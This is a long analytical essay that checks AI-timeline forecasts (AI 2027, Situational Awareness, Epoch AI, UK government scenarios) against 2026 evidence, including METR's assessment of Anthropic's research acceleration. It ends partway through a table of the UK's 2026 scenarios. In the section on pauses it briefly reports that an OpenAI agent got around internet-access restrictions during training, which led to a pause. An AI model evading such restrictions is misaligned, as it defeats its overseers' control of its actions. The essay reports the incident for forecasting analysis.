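One of *AI 2027*'s better-defined predictions will be hard to score because METR doesn't have enough long tasks. At the story's speed, the 80% horizon should reach about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview's was about four hours. Reaching 120 would take almost five more doublings, which at four months each would last until late 2027, so AI would have to improve much faster than that to meet the prediction.

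### How the authors' dates moved

The authors have forecast several milestones since 2025, and their dates can be compared only when they refer to the same milestone. An Automated Coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI so good that the company would rather rely on AI alone for research than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

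| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | About the end of 2028 | – |
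| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

In 2025 the forecast dates moved later, and in 2026 they moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the April change mainly to coding agents improving faster than expected. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also decided that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one year instead of three, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lowering that threshold was a judgement about what the measurements mean, and the measured trend didn't require it.

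By August the group wanted a method that relied less on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028.

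The current uplift is the weak point of this calculation. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from METR's trial, as roughly a lower bound. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4 in an April survey. The same formula gives early 2027 if it uses that average and the 3.5-month doubling time the group derived from such surveys. The forecasters' ranges also remained wide. Lifland's 80% interval for an Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

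On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a SAR in 2027 if nobody substantially and deliberately slowed development. They also gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo's forecast for the SAR moved about a year earlier. Lifland's moved at least two years earlier, since he had not expected even an Automated Coder until 2030. These changes took less than three months, and the biggest single reason for them was a report that METR had published five days before the update.

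### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They saw test scores for unreleased models and data on training, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 people. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

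The main published evidence is a graph of scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

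METR's best guess was that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that training compute was not growing faster than before. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and did little research entirely alone. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had said of an earlier model a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

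Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information from the report. It removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the basis for the 80%. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence allows several interpretations. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

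METR also said it may have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's growth before October 2025 was unusually low, or if progress on easily checked tasks, which dominate AECI, doesn't carry over to other work. It may have underestimated the acceleration if some growth rates have risen again recently. METR saw no shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop further progress within a year, but its view of these limits changed several times during the investigation.

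### From 1.9 to 1.7, and from 1.7 to 2027

The AI Futures Project set out to estimate how much AI alone had sped up progress. The current rate of progress is 1.9 times the old rate. If AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or about 1.7 times the old rate. November 2026 is 19 months after AI 2027 was published, and according to Lifland and colleagues, the scenario doesn't reach this level until five months later. The pace multiplier on this one measure is therefore (19 + 5)/19, or about 1.26. In February, research speed-up had been one of the measures on which reality was behind the scenario.

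Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 takes a much larger increase in research labour. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the increase needed for a full doubling. Progress comes from growing training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2–3 times as fast for the total to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour must rise 4–9 times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the current figure is about 10. That is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but her number depends on several rough assumptions and theirs on informal polls. Cotra works at METR but did not take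 part in the investigation or see the unredacted report.

In August, even the most aggressive of the group's own models, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The group responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and these had a median SAR date of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, with the latest coming from extending the staff's reported productivity gains.

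When a measurement contradicts a model this strongly, either could be wrong. The post examines what might be wrong with the model, reaches no firm conclusion, and warns that it was written quickly. But METR's range starts at 1.3, and with AI's share at 80%, that would mean a speed-up from AI of only 1.24, which would be much less surprising under the model. The forecast keeps only futures that match the figure of 1.7, so it has all the uncertainty of that figure.

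### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

Toby Ord read the AECI graph differently, and Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, considers his reading the strongest objection. Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a single jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord found that progress was about 1.4 times as fast as before. For example, if the index rose by 29 points in a year and eight came from the larger run, the remaining 21 would be 1.4 times an earlier rate of 15. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph with a jump and got 1.63 for the slope after it.

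These corrections affect whether events are ahead of *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* forecast that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Under the rule in its takeoff supplement, algorithms account for half of progress, so overall progress would be (1.9 + 1) / 2, or 1.45, times as fast. METR's central estimate of 1.7 is above this. Ord's 1.4 is below it, at 1 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 1.32, when only AI's contribution is counted.

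Anthropic may also have been catching up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. According to Epoch AI, the whole industry's best scores began improving about 90% faster in April 2024. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company had therefore doubled its pace once, and nobody had attributed OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, because the agents weren't good enough in 2024. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers' models, which fits this explanation, though METR notes that Anthropic's models may just be less tuned to the benchmarks than other companies' models.

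METR's defenders reply that the graph was never the main evidence. AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris said it was the only part of the analysis that Anthropic had not removed, and METR said the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tried to cast doubt on the result using public data but ended up convinced. Still, an argument that depends on hidden evidence can persuade only people who trust METR's judgement. One reason to trust METR here is its good record of publishing results that disappoint AI enthusiasts, including the trial in which AI slowed programmers down.

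Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the speed-up to inputs such as spending, which had also been growing faster. According to Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, they don't settle how large AI's part was. Their explanation is compatible with METR's, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute, because spending can also pay for more staff, data and experiments. If Imas and Garicano are right, AI's share could be well below 80% even though the doubling is real.

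Anthropic's statements were more cautious than METR's. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of that report had a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) says that Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling in September, and that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up by a factor of at least 1.5. A later document for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR explained that its figure was higher because it had included newer, unreleased models.

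All these numbers are inside METR's range, so the disagreement is mostly about a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets requirements that apply once progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters a great deal. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed this threshold. Rodriguez reports that, after METR published, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it had now crossed it, based partly on the models it expected next.

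### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam examined the length of the tasks that AI agents finish inside AI companies. He used success rates by task length that OpenAI published in September and updated in November, and similar data that Google released with Gemini 4 Argon. He found that agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible instructions and faulty tools.

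Estimates based on METR's horizons are about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times as long as the Google figure. The curve in the original *AI 2027* forecast is more than 100 times too high by this standard. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied, so the gap was widening.

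Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. METR's tasks are also tidier than real ones, but Lifland and Jurkovic expected this and added months to their forecast to allow for it. The slow growth is harder for them to explain, since they assumed that AI would close the gap quickly. One possible reason is that staff give agents harder and vaguer tasks as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate, but four months of data from one company aren't enough to confirm this.

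Naam's and METR's results don't directly contradict each other. Naam measured the length of real tasks that agents can finish reliably at OpenAI and Google, while METR measured how quickly benchmark scores are rising at Anthropic. Agents that fail a fifth of 16-minute tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time if she can spot the failures and run many attempts at once. That matches what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI was mainly an assistant.

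But a SAR has to work without human researchers, so Naam's figures are strong evidence against confidence in 2027. Lifland's original threshold for a superhuman coder was six months of work on real tasks, or 1,000 hours. That is 3,750 times 16 minutes, or almost 12 doublings. At four months each, the doublings would take until autumn 2030, and Naam found slower growth than that. Reaching the threshold in 2027 would require AI to improve at real work several times faster than METR's trend for benchmarks. AI 2027 argues that automated research could cause such an acceleration. METR's report gives some evidence that the acceleration has begun, but none yet that it has reached long, messy tasks. Naam used hardly any Anthropic data, because the company hasn't published the kind of detail that OpenAI has.

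### Pauses and a conditional forecast

The November forecast, like the one in August, assumes that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. In 2026, companies slowed down at times. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28, as it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

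In September, after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access during training, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

The August pause was too short to explain much of any delay relative to *AI 2027*. The scenario was then 16 months old, so even a complete two-week halt would have lowered its pace multiplier by only about 3%. A pause without an end date is a bigger problem for scoring. If OpenAI reaches a milestone six months late after pausing for two months, scorers have to estimate how much of the delay the pause caused. It may be less than two months if engineers used the time to prepare the next run, or more if the new safeguards slow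 every run that follows.

The forecast is also about the leading company, and a pause at one company doesn't stop the others. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training runs for three internal models between July and October, while OpenAI was stopping and restarting. METR estimated that Anthropic was then progressing about twice as fast as before, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on September 12 for the whole industry to slow down.

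The forecasters haven't defined how large a slowdown must be to count as "substantial", so people could later dispute whether one happened. A fair scorer would set a threshold now, for instance that the condition fails if every leading company stops training its best models for at least three months before the end of 2027. If there is no such pause and no SAR by then, the forecast was wrong. The forecasters are calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and if governments and companies do as they ask, nobody will know whether a SAR would otherwise have arrived in 2027.

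## Two extrapolations of computing power: Situational Awareness and AI in 2030

The predictions about computing power in *AI 2027* were among its most accurate. Two other forecasts depend much more heavily on computing power. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) extended the growth in computing power to the end of 2027 and concluded that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by then. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025, extends similar trends to 2030 but gives no date for AGI.

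### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, counts orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, in effective compute. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A hundredfold increase is two orders of magnitude, and a threefold increase is about half of one. If a new algorithm gets the same result with a tenth of the computing power, effective compute rises by one order of magnitude.

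| Source of growth | GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023), in orders of magnitude | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Better algorithms | 1–2 | 1–3, best guess 2 |
| Total effective compute | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess 5 |
| Better use of models | From raw text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

Situational Awareness used Epoch AI's estimate that training GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computing power as training GPT-2. Its best data on improvements in algorithms came from image recognition, where the computing power needed for a given accuracy fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI had found a similar trend for language models, with more uncertainty.

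Five orders of magnitude is a factor of 100,000. If training GPT-4 took three months, or about 130,000 minutes, a company could train an equally good model in about a minute by the end of 2027. But Aschenbrenner's yearly trends, half an order of magnitude each for computing and algorithms, add up to only four orders of magnitude over four years, which would make the second jump smaller than the first. Reaching five requires counting from 2022, when OpenAI trained GPT-4, or assuming a training cluster worth more than $100 billion by the end of 2027, which he called plausible rather than likely.

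The last row of the table, which has no numbers, covers what Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling", or removing obvious handicaps from a model that is already capable. For example, letting a model work through a problem step by step can help as much on mathematics as ten times more training. On METR's tests of AI agents, the same underlying GPT-4 improved from 5% to nearly 40% with tools, surrounding software and better training after the main run.

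Aschenbrenner expected models to overcome three more limitations by 2027. They would learn about the company they worked for, as a new employee does, use a computer the way people do, and think for much longer. In 2024 a model could usefully think for a few hundred tokens (fragments of words). He equated this with a few minutes of human thought, and millions of tokens with months. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models later that year, so he was right about the direction of research.

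### From five orders of magnitude to "AGI by 2027"

Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He argued that another jump of the same size would probably produce models that outperform people with PhDs. Once its remaining handicaps were removed, such a model would be a "drop-in remote worker" able to do almost any job that people can do from home. He defined AGI as AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and called it "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He said this forecast "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

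The straight lines plot effective compute, however, and the school ages beside them are Aschenbrenner's own comparison. Critics reject this comparison. GPT-4 beat most high-school students in exams but couldn't do a summer job, so its position on the scale depends on what one measures. Aschenbrenner would answer that it had the intelligence and lacked only memory, tools and practice at long tasks. That may be right, but then his conclusion depends on unhobbling, the part of his estimate that he could not quantify.

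Epoch AI also thinks that computing power drives progress, but says nobody knows how much more computing power AGI would need, or whether it would also need new algorithms. It points out that existing benchmarks may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI, so a model that solved every benchmark might still fall short of an expert.

Aschenbrenner acknowledged large error bars. Companies were running out of internet text to train on, and he saw "a very real chance" that this would stall progress. In an addendum he made a more careful argument for early dates. He wrote that people should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude of effective compute rather than over years. If the amount needed for AGI is equally likely to lie anywhere in the 20 orders of magnitude above GPT-4, covering five of them by the end of 2027 would give a 25% chance of AGI by that date. Growth would slow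 in the early 2030s because companies can't keep multiplying their spending, so if AGI had not arrived by then it might take decades. This argument supports the addendum's conclusion that the most likely date is some time this decade, but it doesn't single out 2027.

He used the same projections to estimate what would happen after AGI. Tens of millions of AI chips, each costing about $1 an hour, could produce about a trillion tokens an hour at 2024 prices. A person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour, so the chips could run the equivalent of up to 200 million people. He set half the chips aside for experiments, which left 100 million automated researchers. Since computing power would still limit experiments, he assumed the researchers would speed up progress on algorithms only tenfold, enough to fit a decade's progress into a year.

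### Clusters, spending and electricity

Aschenbrenner's hardware forecasts are easier to check. The table gives his rough figures, with cluster sizes measured in Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent.

| Year | Chips in the largest training cluster | Cost of that cluster | Its power | World investment in AI that year | AI's power use as a share of US electricity production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
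| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions of dollars | 0.1 GW | $150 billion | 1–2% |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | $500 billion | 5% |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | $2 trillion | 20% |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | $8 trillion | 100% |

His other claims with dates were about business, security and politics:

- By mid-2026 a big technology company such as Google or Microsoft would be earning $100 billion a year from AI.
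- By 2025 or 2026 AI would beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving, and by 2027 or 2028 it would start to automate software engineering widely.
- Within 12 to 24 months American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China unless they improved their security.
- In the next couple of years open-weight models would fall much further behind the best private ones.
- Between late 2026 and 2028 the US government would take charge of AGI development. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

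In mid-2025 the largest clusters were behind schedule. xAI and Meta had each connected roughly 100,000 H100s, which drew about 150 megawatts, half of what the trend implied. By September 2026 the gap had nearly closed. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked xAI's Colossus 2 first, at about 946 megawatts. That is close to the gigawatt that *Situational Awareness* forecast, though the data centre may not use all its power to train one model.

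Investment is ahead of his forecast. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, added up the four companies' spending plans after the first quarter. The $725 billion total was 77% higher than the $410 billion they spent in 2025, and Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have since raised their plans. Some of this money is not for AI, but the total leaves out every other company and government.

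Data centres take years to plan, so part of what Aschenbrenner predicted for 2026 was already under way. He cited rumours of a one-gigawatt cluster in Kuwait and a forecast by the chipmaker AMD, which he calculated implied more than $700 billion of AI spending in 2027. His view was not the consensus, however, and he complained that mainstream analysts expected Nvidia's revenue to grow by only 10–20% in 2025.

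### The 2026 scorecards and the $100 billion claim

In March 2026 one reader had Claude check the essay's predictions against the evidence and had Google's Gemini criticise the results twice. Another reader later started a scorecard that changes as new evidence comes in.

| Claim | Verdict | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities | On track | Second reader |
| Pace of scaling | On track | Second reader |
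| Capital spending | On track | Second reader |
| Open models fall behind | Wrong | Second reader |
| AGI by 2027 | Undecided | Second reader |
| Government project | Undecided | Second reader |
| $100 billion in revenue by mid-2026 | The clearest miss, with a rating of 3.5 | Claude |

A commenter disputed the rating for revenue, for which Claude had given $60 billion as the highest figure so far. The commenter said that being off by less than a factor of two wasn't bad, especially as it was not yet April. The reader who had posted the evaluation agreed that the rating seemed a bit harsh and softened the wording.

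Aschenbrenner based his claim that revenue would reach $100 billion by mid-2026 on reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had doubled in six months, from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. At that rate, it would have reached $100 billion after another 5.6 doublings, or 34 months, in December 2026. He arrived at mid-2026 by assuming $10 billion in early 2025, but even from there the same growth rate would take 20 months, until late 2026.

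| Month | Doubling every six months from $2 billion | Reported annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $6 billion | OpenAI: $6 billion |
| December 2025 | $25 billion | OpenAI: over $20 billion |
| July 2026 | $57 billion | Anthropic: over $65 billion (unconfirmed) |
| August 2026 | $64 billion | OpenAI: over $40 billion |
| September 2026 | $72 billion | OpenAI: nearly $70 billion (unconfirmed) |

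The first two OpenAI figures come from *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). The August figure comes from *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026). Axios reported the September figure, citing unnamed sources. That figure would mean revenue grew about 70% in under seven weeks, so either it or the August figure may be wrong or measure something different. Anthropic's figure comes from a single source quoted in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026).

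If these reports are roughly right, the trend held very well for two and a half years, and the rating of 3.5 was too harsh on the method. But they don't test his actual claim, which was about big technology companies. Microsoft's chief executive put its AI revenue at $13 billion a year in January 2025, up 175% on the year before. At that growth rate, it would have reached about $55 billion by mid-2026.

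The verdict on open models is also disputed. The second reader marked the claim wrong because the best Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the leaders, then wondered whether that verdict was too strong. Companies started keeping their methods secret, as Aschenbrenner expected, but others can catch up by distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Open models still trail the leaders. In September 2026 Xiaomi claimed that its newest open model scored 46.3 on the index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

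Commenters also thought the March evaluation neglected the race between the US and China, which is central to the essay, and the reader who posted the evaluation added a section on it. One commenter saw no arms race, because China was well behind on chips. Another replied that Chinese AI companies had become more competitive since 2024, but that their government was not pushing hard for AGI and was even discouraging imports of Nvidia's chips. Nobody could grade the prediction about leaks to China, because successful spying may stay secret for years.

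The government project that *Situational Awareness* predicts is still possible within the essay's dates, but Washington has done much less so far. According to the Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, top tech firms agreed in September to supervise themselves.

### How Epoch AI extends the trends to 2030

Epoch AI looks at each input to AI development separately and assumes it will keep growing at its recent rate unless there is a clear reason it can't. In 2020, this method would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 reasonably well.

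| Input | Recent growth per year | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for the largest training runs | 4–5 times | 1,000 times that of 2025's leading models |
| Investment | 2–3 times | About $200 billion for the largest cluster |
| Training data | 2.7 times | Mostly from sources other than human-written text |
| Total capacity of leading AI chips | 2.3 times | Same growth rate |
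| Power for the leading companies' AI | 2.1 times | Gigawatts for the largest models |
| AI companies' revenue | 3 times | Hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 |

The figure of 1,000 comes from five years of fourfold growth, since 4⁵ is 1,024.

Data seemed the most obvious limit because public text could run out before 2027. Epoch AI expects companies to use images, audio and video, and to have models generate their own training data, particularly for problems whose answers a computer can check. If one site can't supply enough electricity, companies can spread a training run across several data centres.

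The supply of chips limits how fast training runs can grow. In 2025 a leading run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it was running, so runs could grow faster than total capacity for some time. If runs grow fourfold a year and capacity 2.3-fold, that share reaches about 40% after five years. If runs grow fivefold a year, it would pass 120%, which is impossible. The upper end of Epoch AI's range would therefore require chip production to speed up or training runs to last longer.

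Epoch AI also considered whether more computing had stopped improving models. GPT-4.5, one of the first models trained with much more computing than GPT-4, scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science. A tenfold increase in computing usually brought a gain of 14%, so this result gave no sign of a slowdown. Epoch AI accepted that further growth was getting harder and more expensive. It thought the most likely causes of a slowdown were a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, or shortages of chips and energy. AI that automated research could speed up progress.

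The two forecasts differ most on electricity. Epoch AI projects that AI will use about 1.2% of the world's electricity in 2030, although it says the share could exceed 2%. The US produces roughly a seventh of the world's electricity, so 1.2% is about a tenth of US production. Situational Awareness projects that AI will use as much electricity that year as the US produces. Aschenbrenner assumed about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent throughout, so a cluster with 1,000 times as much computing power needs 1,000 times as much electricity. At Epoch AI's rate of 2.1 times a year, electricity use grows only about 40-fold in five years while computing power grows 1,000-fold, partly because chips become more efficient.

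### Benchmark forecasts and what happened

Epoch AI projected capabilities by extrapolating scores on benchmarks where AI was already improving. It presented the results as a minimum because this method can't predict when AI will start to make progress on tasks it can't yet do at all.

- **Software:** AI would solve benchmarks of well-defined software problems, such as SWE-bench, in 2026, and RE-Bench's longer research problems in 2027.
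- **Mathematics:** AI could solve FrontierMath as early as 2027 and would help mathematicians find relevant results, sketch arguments and turn proofs into a form that computers can check.
- **Biology:** Within a few years AI would solve PoseBusters, which tests predictions of how small molecules bind to proteins. By 2030 it would probably answer open-ended questions about biology, but hardly any drug it had helped to discover would be on the market, because clinical trials take years.
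- **Weather:** AI forecasts already beat traditional ones at ranges from hours to weeks. They would give more reliable probabilities and get better at predicting rare events, but would not necessarily reach further ahead.

AI improved at mathematics faster than forecast. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer measure progress.

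The test had changed in the meantime, so the old and new scores are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has only 43 problems, after a review that corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored 58%, so most of the rise must be real.

Epoch AI gave proving a substantial new theorem without help as an example of a task on which AI showed little progress. It thought AI might do this before 2030 but had no trend to extrapolate. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many include proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. If even a small share are correct and important, AI reached this milestone at about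 the same time as it solved the benchmark.

### Why SWE-bench can't settle the software forecast

SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to check whether a model has solved each of its 500 problems. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

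That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others and failed these would score about 84%, so a nearly perfect programmer could score only 80%. A higher score, such as 95%, would require passing some of the faulty tests, which a model could do if it had memorized the expected solutions. The forecasts of 85% in *AI 2027* and 88% in AI Digest's survey fall in the range where scores measure programming ability least reliably, as does Epoch AI's forecast that AI would solve the benchmark in 2026. OpenAI sells coding models and isn't a neutral judge, but Epoch AI also rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

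### From computing power to useful work

Epoch AI expected AI assistants to make desk-based research at least 10–20% more productive by 2030. It took this range from trials with programmers that began in 2023. METR's later trial with programmers was too imprecise to confirm or refute the estimate.

Faster work doesn't always lead to more useful results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but that software releases had risen by only 30% and downloads had not risen to match (described in MIT Sloan, 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). Extrapolating computing power could not have produced these numbers in either forecast, because they depend on what people choose to build and whether anyone wants it.

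Revenue is a partial exception. The annual revenues reported for OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 add up to more than $105 billion, about 3.5 times what those two companies and xAI together were earning at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's trend implied a threefold increase over the whole year. This revenue shows that customers find AI worth paying for, but not that it can replace the people who use it, which Aschenbrenner's claim about AGI depends on. His forecasts of spending and power could all come true by the end of 2027 without AI being able to do a researcher's job.

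## Scenario sets for 2030 written for governments

Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI each projected one main course for AI. Governments often prefer to compare several futures, because a policy that suits one may fail in another. These scenario sets usually don't include probabilities. Officials are asked to suppose that each future has arrived and work out whether a planned policy would still work. For example, a retraining scheme for office workers might work well if companies use AI to produce more with the same staff, but fail if companies dismiss most of their office workers.

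The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, has published two sets of five scenarios for 2030. It calls them tools for testing policy and says they are not predictions.

### The first UK set

The Government Office for Science prepared the first set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The office dated it January 2024 but did not publish it until April 2025. It consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government for this and a related paper on AI risks.

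The team began with 27 factors that were both important and uncertain, such as how autonomous AI would become and whether chips would be scarce. It grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": capability, access, safety, use and international cooperation. For each one, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. Using a technique called morphological analysis, the team compared the outcomes in pairs and discarded combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to help choose five scenarios for their diversity and interest rather than their likelihood.

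The table gives the office's scores, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A high access score means that many developers can build and adapt the best models.

| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source developers release powerful agents that criminals and terrorists use | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Big companies' specialised systems replace workers | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
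| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems spread, and so does fraud | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A big company releases what it calls AGI, which nobody can fully test | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | AI stays unreliable and investors move on | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The office left new UK policies out of the scenarios so that officials could test their own, and it deliberately included no largely favourable future. It also had researchers discuss the scenarios with 32 members of the public, who put safety above everything else.

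### The five scenarios of June 2026

The Government Office for Science published the second set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in 2026, after large increases in AI abilities, investment and use. The office also pointed to the rise of Chinese open-weight models and a shift in US policy from safety towards growth. Staff from the government's AI Security Institute and its technology department worked on the update, and officials from across government attended workshops. Outside advisers and reviewers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the economists Diane Coyle and Anton Korinek.

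The office kept its five uncertainties and added job displacement as a sixth, because AI could spread widely without replacing many workers. It scores each scenario against the range it considers plausible for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than that of 2026.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
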